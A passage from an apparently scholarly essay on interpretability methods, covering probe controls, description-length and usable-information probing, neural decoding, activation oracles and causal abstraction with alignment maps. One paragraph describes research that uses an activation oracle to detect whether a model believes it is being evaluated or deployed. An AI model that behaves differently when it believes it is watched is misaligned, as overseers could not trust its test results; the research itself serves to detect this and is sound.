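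The argument is valid, and it is roughly analogous to Newman's objection to claims about pure structure. Any network that gives different inputs different activations keeps all the information in those inputs, whether or not it has learned anything. If "the network represents Z" meant only that its activations carry information about Z, the claim would be as trivial as Newman said claims about pure structure were.

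The same paper also criticises control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, and a good tagger has to use the sentence to decide which, but in a control task the word always has the same tag. The ideal probe for such a task is a lookup table that returns the tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. The paper argues that by rewarding low control accuracy, Hewitt and Liang favour probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising is a normal part of knowing a language.

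Control accuracy also depends on the network and layer being probed. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced a trained network with one whose weights were random, accuracy on the random tags fell sharply for all three of its probing methods. In ELMo, a linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right from layer 1 and 65.2% from layer 2, perhaps because it is harder to tell from layer 2 which word the network is processing. On the real tags, the scores are 97.2% and 96.6%. Since layer 1 is slightly more accurate but layer 2 is clearly more selective, Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

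### Information that a limited decoder can use

Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network might make grammar easier to extract without adding information, but say that nobody had defined "easier" rigorously, with one possible exception. This was Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an encrypted message. It carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text, but only for a reader with unlimited computing power. They therefore fix a family V of permitted decoders and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected error, in bits, that any decoder in V can reach:

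H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y given X), over all f in V.

The usable information is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the same quantity for decoders that don't see X. If V contains every function, this is ordinary information. If V is smaller, processing can create usable information, as decryption does.

Suppose the four words in the toy network are equally common. The layer's two numbers then carry one bit about grammatical number and one bit about the mixed property (singular and feline, or plural and canine). If V contains only linear probes, the usable information about grammatical number is still one bit, but the usable information about the mixed property is zero, because no linear probe can do better on average than giving each answer a probability of one half.

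Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used this definition in *Conditional probing* (2021) to answer the argument from processing. A code that assigns each sentence a unique whole number carries as much information as BERT's activations but is useless in practice. They conclude that measuring total information was never the purpose of probing.

They also returned to the two layers of ELMo. They trained one linear probe on layer 0 alone and another on layer 0 together with a later layer, then subtracted the first result from the second. The difference is the usable information that the later layer adds to the word itself. For a coarse set of 17 tags, layer 1 adds 0.22 bits and layer 2 adds 0.20. When they instead compared a probe on each later layer alone with the layer 0 probe, the figures were 0.20 and 0.16. Layer 1 scores higher than layer 2 by both methods, but about half of the gap in the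 second comparison comes from how easily a probe can identify the word.

V still has to be chosen. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes things, say that the reasons for it should come from outside the theory, and decline to name a correct family. A naturalness constraint could re-enter here, since someone has to say which decoders count as reasonable. Harding would base the answer on what the network's later layers can compute.

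### Charging for complexity

Instead of banning complicated probes, a researcher can charge for them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have a list of activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They agree in advance on a design for a probe and a way to train it. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without help, at a cost of log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions make for short messages. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total is called the online code length:

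L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where pᵢ is the probe after training on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose there are eight yes/no labels, in blocks of two, two and four. One property is so regular that the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third. For another property, the probability is still 0.5 in the second block but reaches 0.95 in the third. For labels set by coin tosses, it never rises above 0.5.

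| Labels | First block (bits) | Second block (bits) | Third block (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned early | 2 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Learned late | 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 4.30 |
| Coin tosses | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

In the third block, the probe predicts the first two properties equally well, but the code for the property it learned late is almost 50% longer. The online code is therefore longer when the probe learns slowly. Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels, so a complicated probe directly makes the code longer. The two codes gave similar results.

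They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. At ELMo's layer 0, this probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). This makes some sense because layer 0 has no access to the sentence, and the random tags don't depend on it. But the random tags needed a longer code, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real tags. At layer 1, the code lengths were 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. The method behind the variational code also removes units that a probe doesn't need. At layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at layer 0 ranked the two sets of tags wrongly in eight, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten.

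In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) prefer to keep accuracy and complexity separate. They train many probes and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. The probes that no other probe beats on both counts form a frontier. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe can memorise its training data when the labels are randomly shuffled.

The frontiers show why simplicity can't be the only standard. If we want the simplest probe to do well, the best code for a word is a list with one place for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else. This code contains no grammar, yet it beats BERT at part of speech when the probe is very simple. It succeeds because a word's part of speech depends largely on which word it is. A dictionary of the tags in the training data gets 86% of English test words right. Even on the real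 task, then, it is hard to separate memorising words from finding grammar.

For this reason they recommend harder tasks, such as identifying which word each word in a sentence depends on. On English, their overall score for accuracy across all levels of complexity was 0.57 for BERT. It was 0.40 for fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context, and 0.32 for the code with one place per word.

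### A simple rule that passes every test

These methods are good at detecting memorisation, but a gruesome rule may need none. Suppose a network has a layer with three numbers. The number p is 1 for plural words and 0 for singular ones, c is 1 for words for dogs and 0 for words for cats, and the third number is p × c. The mixed property from the toy network is then

mixed = 1 − p − c + 2(p × c).

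The label is 1 for singular cat words and plural dog words, such as "tabby" and "poodles", and 0 for plural cat words and singular dog words, such as "tabbies" and "poodle". A linear probe needs only three weights and a bias, which it can learn from a handful of words. It will then be right about every other cat or dog word that the layer encodes in the same way.

Such a probe passes all the tests. It succeeds on held-out words. Its selectivity is high because a layer with only these three numbers doesn't distinguish "poodle" from "terrier", so the probe would do badly on random tags for individual words. The online code is short because the probe learns quickly. On a plot of accuracy against complexity, the probe has perfect accuracy and very few weights. If the four kinds of word are equally common, the linearly usable information is one full bit, the same as for grammatical number. This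 arrangement is plausible, since researchers have found similar combinations of features linearly readable in real language models.

Some would say that the methods give the right answer here. I(V), selectivity and code length all measure how accessible a property is, and the layer makes the mixed property easy to read, which is a fact about the network worth knowing. It would be a mistake, though, to infer that the network uses the property. The third number might be there for some other purpose, and only an intervention could show whether it is.

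A version of Goodman's own example is harder to rule out than random labels. Its tags match the usual ones in every sentence written before 2040, but swap noun and verb in sentences written from then on. Every label in the Penn Treebank stays the same, so a probe for the new tags is the same probe, with the same accuracy, selectivity, code length and usable information. These measures are all calculated from labels and activations, so they can't distinguish two properties that have the same labels.

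One could respond by also penalising properties with longer definitions, because "noun" is shorter than "noun before 2040, and verb from then on". But which definition is shorter depends on the language used, which was Goodman's objection. The variational code has a related weakness. The number of bits it assigns to a set of weights depends on a prior, an assumption made in advance about which weights are likely, and *Pareto Probing* warns that a researcher can always "hack" the prior to favour some probes over others.

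Linear probes also depend on a starting vocabulary. In the original toy network, the layer's two values encoded species and grammatical number. If we rewrite the layer so that its two values encode species and the mixed property instead, no information is lost, since we can recover grammatical number from the new pair. But a linear probe can now read the mixed property perfectly and can do no better than chance, on average, at reading grammatical number. With these values, "plural" is the gruesome predicate. A researcher can defend the original values by pointing out that they are the ones the network's next layer receives. That is a good reason, but it is based on how the network works, not on any measure of simplicity.

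### Controls in recent studies

Researchers still use these methods. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) closely follows Hewitt and Liang's recipe, giving every distinct word in its data a random part of speech and reporting selectivity. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description-length probes, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) builds on the idea of a limited family of decoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on interpreting networks, presents selectivity as a standard baseline and states that high selectivity shows that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That claim is too strong if "genuinely" is meant to exclude gruesome properties, because the probe for the mixed property would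 be highly selective too.

A researcher who suspects that a probe is using a particular simple rule can design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that separate a language model's internal states into those that lead to success and those that lead to failure. The states come from different positions in a sequence, and the success rate varies with position, so a probe could do well by identifying the position and predicting its usual success rate. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did for words. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that every position keeps its success rate but the labels no longer match the individual states.

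The study scores probes by the probability that they rank a successful state above a failed one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 of its main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence that the probes read more than position, but it doesn't show what else they read. A probe that detected the difficulty of each question could also beat the shuffled control. Ruling that out would take another control, with labels shuffled among questions of similar difficulty.

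## Decoders that compute the answer themselves

A probe that predicts random word tags must have memorised them, but a probe that finds something the network might well compute is harder to judge. If a layer still contains the input, a powerful enough decoder can work out the answer from that input, and its success then shows only that the answer can be computed from the input. Neuroscientists met this problem when they looked for probabilities in small networks, and it now arises with language models that describe other models' activations in plain English. The properties in these cases are natural on any reasonable account, so the cases test whether a naturalness constraint helps when nobody has proposed anything like "grue".

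### Combining two cues

Suppose someone has to judge the direction of a singing bird. Sight suggests 10 degrees and hearing suggests 20, but sight is more reliable. Call the two readings x₁ and x₂, and let v₁ and v₂ be the variances of their errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and no direction is likelier than another beforehand, the best estimate and its variance are

estimate = (x₁/v₁ + x₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

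variance = 1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂).

The estimate and its variance together describe the posterior, the probability of each direction given the evidence. With variances of 1 for sight and 4 for hearing, the estimate is 12 degrees and its variance is 0.8.

Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained small networks on nine tasks of this kind. In the cue combination task, two groups of simulated neurons respond noisily to the same stimulus. A multiplier called the gain sets how strongly each group fires, and a higher gain makes the group more reliable. During training, the networks received only the true value of the stimulus as feedback, never a probability. They still came close to the best possible estimates, and did much better than models that ignored reliability. Orhan and Ma trained one network on just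 50 examples, all with equal gains in the two groups. When the gains differed, it gave more weight to the more reliable group, and its error was only 10.9% above the optimum.

A network could produce good estimates without representing how uncertain they are. Orhan and Ma tested for this by freezing the hidden layer of a trained network and connecting it to a new network that also received a third cue. If the third cue is 20 degrees with a variance of 0.8, the best combined estimate is 16, but the new network can compute this only if the frozen layer carries information about the reliability of the first two cues. The new network's estimates were nearly optimal. Orhan and Ma concluded that the hidden layer had largely preserved the width of the posterior, and that probabilistic inference emerges naturally in ordinary networks.

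### A network that copies its input

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, reply that a "copycat" network would pass the same test. Suppose the frozen layer just repeats the readings of 10 and 20 and the variances of 1 and 4 that it received. The new network can then combine all three cues itself and still get 16. They use the term "readout fallacy" for concluding from a successful decoder that the layer has done the probabilistic computation.

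They therefore add a second requirement, which is that the layer should discard whatever the posterior doesn't depend on. For example, two readings of 12 degrees with a variance of 1.6 each give the same posterior as the readings of 10 and 20. A layer that represents only the posterior is in the same state in both cases, while a copycat's states differ. In general, if X is the input and z is the quantity to be estimated, the ideal representation r is the one with the smallest

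I(X; r), subject to I(z; X | r) ≤ α,

where α is the small amount of information about z that the layer may lose.

Kalburge and Lengyel approximate these quantities with probes. One non-linear probe is trained to predict the posterior from the hidden layer, and another to reconstruct the input. If the first does well and the second does badly, they call the layer a strong probabilistic representation. A weak one may also retain the input, as long as a linear probe can easily decode the posterior. For comparison, they built a copycat network and a network whose hidden layer encodes only the posterior.

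They repeated two of Orhan and Ma's simpler tasks, cue combination and coordinate transformation, in which the network estimates the sum of two stimuli. They could decode the posterior satisfactorily in both. But in most cases the trained networks compressed their inputs no more than the copycat did.

The third task was Kalman filtering, in which a network tracks a changing quantity through 40 noisy measurements. Copying should be harder here, because the hidden layer had only 13 units. The networks tracked the quantity accurately and discarded some of the older measurements, though fewer than an ideal filter would. The posterior was considerably harder to decode from these networks than from either comparison network, and became harder to decode during training. Cutting the layer to five units did not produce a probabilistic representation either.

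In cue combination, linear probes could read the posterior from the trained network, but they could also read it from the copycat, because the logarithm of the posterior is a weighted sum of the input neurons' firing rates. In coordinate transformation, the posterior was easier to read linearly from the trained network than from the copycat, but the gap between linear and non-linear probes did not differ significantly from the gap in untrained networks.

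An earlier conference paper, *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), organises the tests under three criteria:

- Generalisation means that the representation still works under conditions absent from training. The paper trained networks at gains of 0.25 and 0.5 and tested them at gains up to 1.25. The posteriors decoded from them were not consistently better than those of a model that gets the estimate right but assumes the same uncertainty every time.
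- Invariance means that the layer ignores irrelevant details of the input, which the paper tests by trying to reconstruct the input. None of the networks compressed it adequately.
- Representational simplicity means that later layers could easily read the posterior. The paper compares linear and non-linear probes for the posterior's variance, and training did not consistently close the gap between them.

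At the untrained gains, the networks' own estimates worsened less than the decoded posteriors did. Kalburge and Lengyel found that the estimates became only mildly worse.

These results weaken the case for inferring a probabilistic representation from a decodable posterior. They are weaker evidence that the networks don't use uncertainty. Nobody edited the posterior in the hidden layer to see whether the output changed, and a layer that retains its input could still use a posterior computed alongside it. The tasks may also have given the networks little need to represent uncertainty separately, since each network had one hidden layer and only had to output a single best estimate.

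A naturalness constraint would not have ruled out the copycat network, because both the decoded quantity and the decoder are natural. The quantity is a probability distribution over directions, which is the textbook solution to the task. The decoder only has to apply Bayes' theorem to the copied inputs, and in cue combination a weighted sum is enough.

A different notion of "natural" might do better. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines the natural ways to represent a feature, in a footnote, as those available to the smallest two-layer network that computes it. This definition would tend to exclude the copycat, because a network with very few hidden units has no room to copy a hundred input neurons. But it relies on economy, much as Kalburge and Lengyel do, and doesn't address whether the decoded property is natural.

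### Decoding from brains

Many neuroscientists had relied on the same inference when reading information from brain scans. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call it the decoder's dictum. Under this dictum, being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Its defenders usually restrict themselves to linear decoders, arguing that a single neuron could compute a similar weighted sum. Ritchie and colleagues accept that linear decoders are biologically plausible but argue that these decoders are still "informationally greedy", meaning they use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

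Their best examples come from parts of the brain that scientists already understand fairly well. Most cells in MT+, an area that specialises in visual motion, respond to the direction of movement, whereas fewer than half the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet decoders of brain scans identify motion more accurately from V1. Ritchie and colleagues quote results from Seymour and colleagues in which accuracy was 86% for V1 and 65% for MT+. The decoders seem to benefit from a bias in V1's response that has little to do with how the brain encodes motion. Failures to decode can also mislead. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of faces from scans of certain areas in macaques, although recordings from single cells showed that those areas represent it strongly.

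Part of this criticism applies only to brain scans, which measure blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, whereas researchers can read every number in an artificial network's activation. But the complaint that decoders are greedy applies to both, because training rewards a decoder for using any difference that improves its predictions.

Ritchie and colleagues don't think it is enough for a decoder to predict behaviour, since a brain area may carry information that the brain doesn't use but that correlates with information it does use. They prefer to test a psychological model of how the brain reads the activity. For example, Carlson and Ritchie trained linear decoders to separate categories of objects and measured how far each pattern of activity lay from the boundary. A standard theory of decisions predicts that people respond faster to clear cases, and reaction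 times were shorter for patterns further from the boundary. Ritchie and colleagues consider this approach promising but don't claim that it proves what the brain represents.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate the kinds of evidence that such studies provide. Let s be the feature of interest, n any other feature, and r the neural response. Three of their four dimensions are ratios between 0 and 1:

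| Dimension | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | r tells us about s | I(s; r) / H(s) |
| Specificity | r varies mostly because s varies | I(s; r) / H(r) |
| Invariance | for a fixed s, r does not depend on n | 1 − I(n; r given s) / H(r given s) |

The fourth, functionality, corresponds to Harding's condition of use. Decoding accuracy measures sensitivity. A copycat network has high sensitivity to the posterior but low specificity, because much of its activity varies with details that don't affect the posterior.

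Pohl and colleagues also distinguish two easily confused uses of a decoder. A decoder used to measure how much information a response carries should be as flexible as the data allow, while one used to model how the brain reads the response should be limited to what the brain could plausibly do. Pimentel and colleagues had the first use in mind when they recommended the most accurate probe, and Harding had something like the second in mind when proposing probes as stand-ins for later layers.

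These measures can't replace a judgement about which features to compare. Pohl and colleagues imagine looking for a brain response to the ripeness of apples. If all the red apples are ripe and all the green ones are unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Including ripe green apples would help distinguish the two, but a researcher has to think of colour first.

The three ratios also do not favour natural properties. In the toy network with four equally common words, the layer's two numbers together have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.5 to grammatical number, and an invariance of 0 to species. The values are the same for the mixed property (singular and feline, or plural and canine), and only functionality distinguishes it from grammatical number.

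### How a language model describes activations

A language model can serve as a decoder of another model's activations. The *Activation Oracles* (2025) paper trains models to answer any question about them in ordinary language. Most probes can return only a label or a number, so this is a far more flexible kind of decoder. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the set-up, which works as follows:

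1. A researcher gives some text to the model under study, the target, and records its activations at one layer. There is one list of numbers for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.
2. The researcher writes a question for the oracle, with one placeholder for each recorded activation. The oracle is a copy of the target with some additional training.
3. While the oracle processes the question, the researcher inserts the recorded activations at the placeholders.
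4. The oracle writes an answer, one token at a time, as it would for any other prompt.

This is possible because the oracle and the target have the same design, so their activations are lists of the same length. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training uses conversations about activations, yes/no classification tasks, and predicting the text just before or after the tokens whose activations the oracle receives.

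*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, examined whether a model believed that it was being tested or that real people were using it. The researchers took an activation from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the model and asked the oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They then compared the scores the oracle gave to "evaluation" and "deployment" as its next token. Since a model may favour whichever option comes last, they asked the question in both orders and averaged the results.

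The oracle might answer correctly without reading any belief from the activation. If it can recover the rough content of the text, it can work out for itself whether the text looks like a test, just as a probe can calculate a posterior from copied inputs.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility with two earlier methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Privileged information is information that we can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a model that has had no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations for the whole text into a model trained to answer questions about them. The test questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a control, the researchers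 gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, with no activations.

| Method | What the model receives | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | All activations from one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Control | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The figures are average accuracies over six kinds of fact. Neither method beats the control, so these questions can't show whether a description contains anything beyond the input.

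A model given only the activations could still rely on the input text if it could reconstruct that text from them. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct text from LLaMA's activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of LLaMA and asked it the same questions. Its accuracy, averaged over the six kinds of fact, was again 0.64. It was more accurate than LIT on the country a food comes from (0.59 against 0.45) but less accurate on an athlete's sport (0.76 against 0.84).

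A fairer test needs facts that the target knows and the describing model doesn't. Li and colleagues invented people, wrote biographies and interviews for them, and trained the target on these texts. In one version, a person's name was a good clue to their country and tastes. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only control. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because it counts only the first 20 tokens and the control tends to give longer answers. When Li and colleagues shuffled the facts so that names were no longer a clue, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. In a third version, with fantasy names and fantasy facts, both methods scored zero on every question, even though Li and colleagues had confirmed that the target had learned the facts.

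They also reversed the arrangement, teaching the fantasy biographies to the describing model and not to the target. A faithful description of the target's knowledge should then score zero. LIT averaged 0.27 over six questions and Patchscopes averaged 0.37. When the target had learned the biographies too, the averages were about the same, at 0.24 and 0.35. The describing model apparently got the name in the text from the activations and the rest from its own training.

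This is strong evidence against taking such descriptions at face value, but both models had about eight billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. Scores in the last tests were also low throughout, and a linear probe averaged only 0.25 when the target knew the facts, so the facts may have been hard for any method to extract. Li and colleagues still regard descriptions in words as a promising tool, but they argue that we cannot tell from the usual tests whose knowledge a description contains.

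Later work responds mainly by changing the training and the tests. *Activation Oracles* uses larger and more varied training data, and requires its oracles to report information that is in the activations but not stated in the text, including for fine-tuned models whose activations were not in the training data. This is closer to what Li and colleagues asked for, because the text alone does not contain the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* accepts that oracles are still hard to evaluate because they can reconstruct the text. It proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers, and a stronger signal when inserting them. These changes could make an oracle depend more on the activations, but they could also make it better at reconstructing the text.

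*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* examines the opposite failure, in which an activation contains a concept but the oracle doesn't report it. It finds that oracles given further training can have such blind spots for particular concepts. So if an oracle doesn't mention a concept, we can't conclude that the target lacks it.

A naturalness constraint on the decoded properties would not help here, because an oracle answers in English, and words such as the names of countries and sports are already highly entrenched. When a describing model reports a favourite food that the target never learned, the error is not caused by a grue-like predicate.

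The constraint could instead apply to the relation between activation and answer. Maley's condition would not help, since countries have no natural order. A stricter condition might rule out any relation that takes billions of weights to compute, but it would rule out the oracle's correct answers along with its mistakes. It would still allow the weighted sum that reads a posterior from a copycat network.

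Li and colleagues suggest a more useful check, using inputs that the target and the describing model would answer differently. If giving the describing model the target's activations changes its description to match the target's answer, the information probably came from the target. For the question about evaluation and deployment, a researcher could look for texts that the oracle's own model classifies as a test and the target classifies as real use.

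## Algorithms found in networks that were never trained

When a decoder can work out an answer for itself, researchers need interventions to find out whether the network uses that answer. Causal abstraction, a framework for comparing networks with algorithms, makes interventions the main test. In this framework, a network implements an algorithm if edits to the network have the same effects as the matching edits to the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, got perfect scores on a test of this kind even with untrained language models.

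### Swapping part of an activation

The standard example is hierarchical equality, a task psychologists have used to study abstract thought in young children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and must say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for two squares followed by two circles, because the objects match in both pairs. The answer is also yes for a star and a moon followed by a circle and a triangle, because the objects differ in both pairs. The answer is no for two squares followed by a circle and a triangle.

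Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat an algorithm as a causal model, in which each variable follows from others by a fixed rule and a researcher can override any of them. The obvious algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables, L for the left pair and R for the right:

L = (x₁ = x₂), R = (x₃ = x₄), output = (L = R).

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The algorithm runs on the base, except that one variable takes the value it would have had for the source. Suppose the base is two squares followed by a circle and a triangle. Then L is "yes", R is "no", and the output is "no". If the source has a star and a moon on the left, its L is "no". Replacing the base's L with this value makes L and R equal, so the output changes to "yes".

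To make the matching change in the network, a researcher then runs it on both inputs, copies the part of the source's activation that is supposed to hold L into the base's activation, and runs the later layers. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now answer "yes".

This requires a claim about which part of the activation holds L. In the simplest version, called constructive abstraction, each variable has its own set of neurons and no two sets overlap. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which this works. Each object is a single number, and two neurons in the first layer compute

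max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Both neurons are at zero if the two objects are the same, and exactly one is above zero if they differ. So L is "yes" exactly when the two neurons have equal values, and the same holds for R with another two neurons.

Networks that learn the task from examples are rarely organized so neatly. In earlier work, Geiger and others could not find sets of neurons that corresponded to L and R in a trained network, but they succeeded after rotating the layer's coordinates.

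### Alignment maps

Rotation helps when each number in a layer mixes two variables. For example, a layer's two numbers might be L − R and L + R, where L and R are each 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Copying either number from the source to the base interferes with both variables. But half the sum of the two numbers is L and half their difference is R, so the researcher can convert the activation to these coordinates, replace the base's L with the source's, and convert it back. Apart from scale, the conversion is a rotation by 45 degrees.

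An alignment map, written φ, is any invertible function used in this way. If h_base and h_source are the two activations, the edited activation is

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the coordinates for L taken from φ(h_source)).

Distributed alignment search is a method for finding φ. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates for each variable. They then collect many pairs of base and source inputs and calculate what the algorithm would output after each swap. They train φ, keeping the network's weights fixed, to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The score on new pairs is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

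Researchers use a probe only to read an activation, but they also use an alignment map to write one, by applying its inverse to build the edited activation. The search compares only final outputs and doesn't separately check that the coordinates labelled L have any sensible connection with the left pair.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, in the sense that all such swaps come out right. They make five assumptions:

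1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could put them in a numbered list. This is true of all finite texts.
2. The network gives different inputs different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some activation makes the network give that output without a tie.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. It has a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
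5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They show that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1 if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail for language models with very large vocabularies, although in practice nearly every output seems reachable.

The idea of the proof already works for the four-word toy network, where the layer's first number encodes the species and only the second affects the verb. We can suppose any second number above one half produces "run".

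A perverse algorithm could use species as its intermediate variable. Call a word "mixed" if it is singular and feline or plural and canine. The algorithm outputs "run" if the word is both canine and mixed, or neither, which gives the right verb for all four words. But it implies that changing the species variable alone switches the verb, whereas overwriting the network's species number does not change the verb.

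To make the network fit, we choose an alignment map that gives every word its own code in both coordinates:

| Word | Activation | Coordinate for species | Spare coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| cats | 0, 1 | 20 | 20 |
| dog | 1, 0 | 30 | 30 |
| dogs | 1, 1 | 40 | 40 |

Suppose the base is "cat" and the source is "dog". After the swap, the coordinates are 30 and 10. No word produces this combination, so we can choose which activation it stands for. The algorithm combines the canine species from "dog" with the mixed property from "cat" and outputs "run". We pick an activation that no word uses and that makes the network output "run", such as (0.2, 0.9), and define φ to map it to (30, 10). We do the same for all twelve such combinations, giving each its own unused activation with the right verb. The network's output then matches the algorithm's after every swap, so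 IIA is 100%. A neater map would work for this algorithm, but this method works for any algorithm that gives the right verb for all four words.

With infinitely many inputs, we need to make sure we don't run out of activations. A countable list of inputs and swaps uses only countably many. Small changes to an activation have small effects on the output, so any activation that clearly gives "run" has uncountably many neighbours that also give "run". The full proof applies the recipe layer by layer.

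In the toy network, trying all the edits distinguished grammatical number from the mixed property. An unrestricted alignment map removes that distinction because it also lets the researcher choose what counts as changing one variable and leaving the rest alone. The map is a gerrymandered decoding, since we built it one swap at a time to give the answers we wanted.

Philosophers reached similar results earlier. Newman showed that any large enough collection can have any structure. Hilary Putnam and John Searle later argued that, on a naive definition, far too many physical systems count as running a given program. A common response was that to run a program, a system must also have the right causal structure, so that it would behave correctly if its states were different. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger argument of the same kind, because the network meets this causal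 requirement too.

### From the proof to experiments

Because a map can exist without anyone being able to find it, Sutter and colleagues ran alignment searches with three types of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, so they searched only for the best sets of neurons. The linear map is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The third is a reversible network, a neural network designed so that each layer can be undone exactly.

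The experiments started with a network for hierarchical equality that had three layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate. Each search used 1.28 million swaps for training and 10,000 new ones for testing. The experiments tested three algorithms. The first computes both L and R before comparing them, the second computes only L as a separate step, and the third copies the first object into its intermediate variable and does everything else at the end.

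With linear maps, IIA for the two algorithms that use L was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the network keeps these variables in its early layers. With the reversible network as the map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the results no longer pointed to the early layers.

In a network with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% IIA in the first layer for the algorithm with both L and R, where guessing would give about 50%. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores.

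The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% accuracy with all three types of map. Sutter and colleagues say the limited capacity of their reversible network explains this apparent counterexample to the theorem. They checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activation, so the activations still held the information. When they trained the map on only 1,000 swaps, it got over 99% of those swaps right. With the full training set, it never got above 55%, even on the swaps it had trained on.

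The network makes the first object's identity hard to recover because it produces similar activations for inputs with the same values of L and R. In the third layer, the closest such activations were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differ in L or R. So a low score from a limited map can still be informative. Here it shows that the identity is hard to recover, though a larger map might have succeeded.

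### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues ran a more realistic test using indirect object identification. A model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other person's name.

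They looked for this algorithm in Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. They used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, of which only the two larger ones ever learn the task. With the reversible network as the alignment map, the algorithm fitted models of all four sizes. The fit was perfect for the untrained versions but worse for the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million weights, possibly because their activations had become so concentrated in a few directions that the map could no longer extract the necessary information.

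The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A reversible network with eight layers reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Versions with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only for the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

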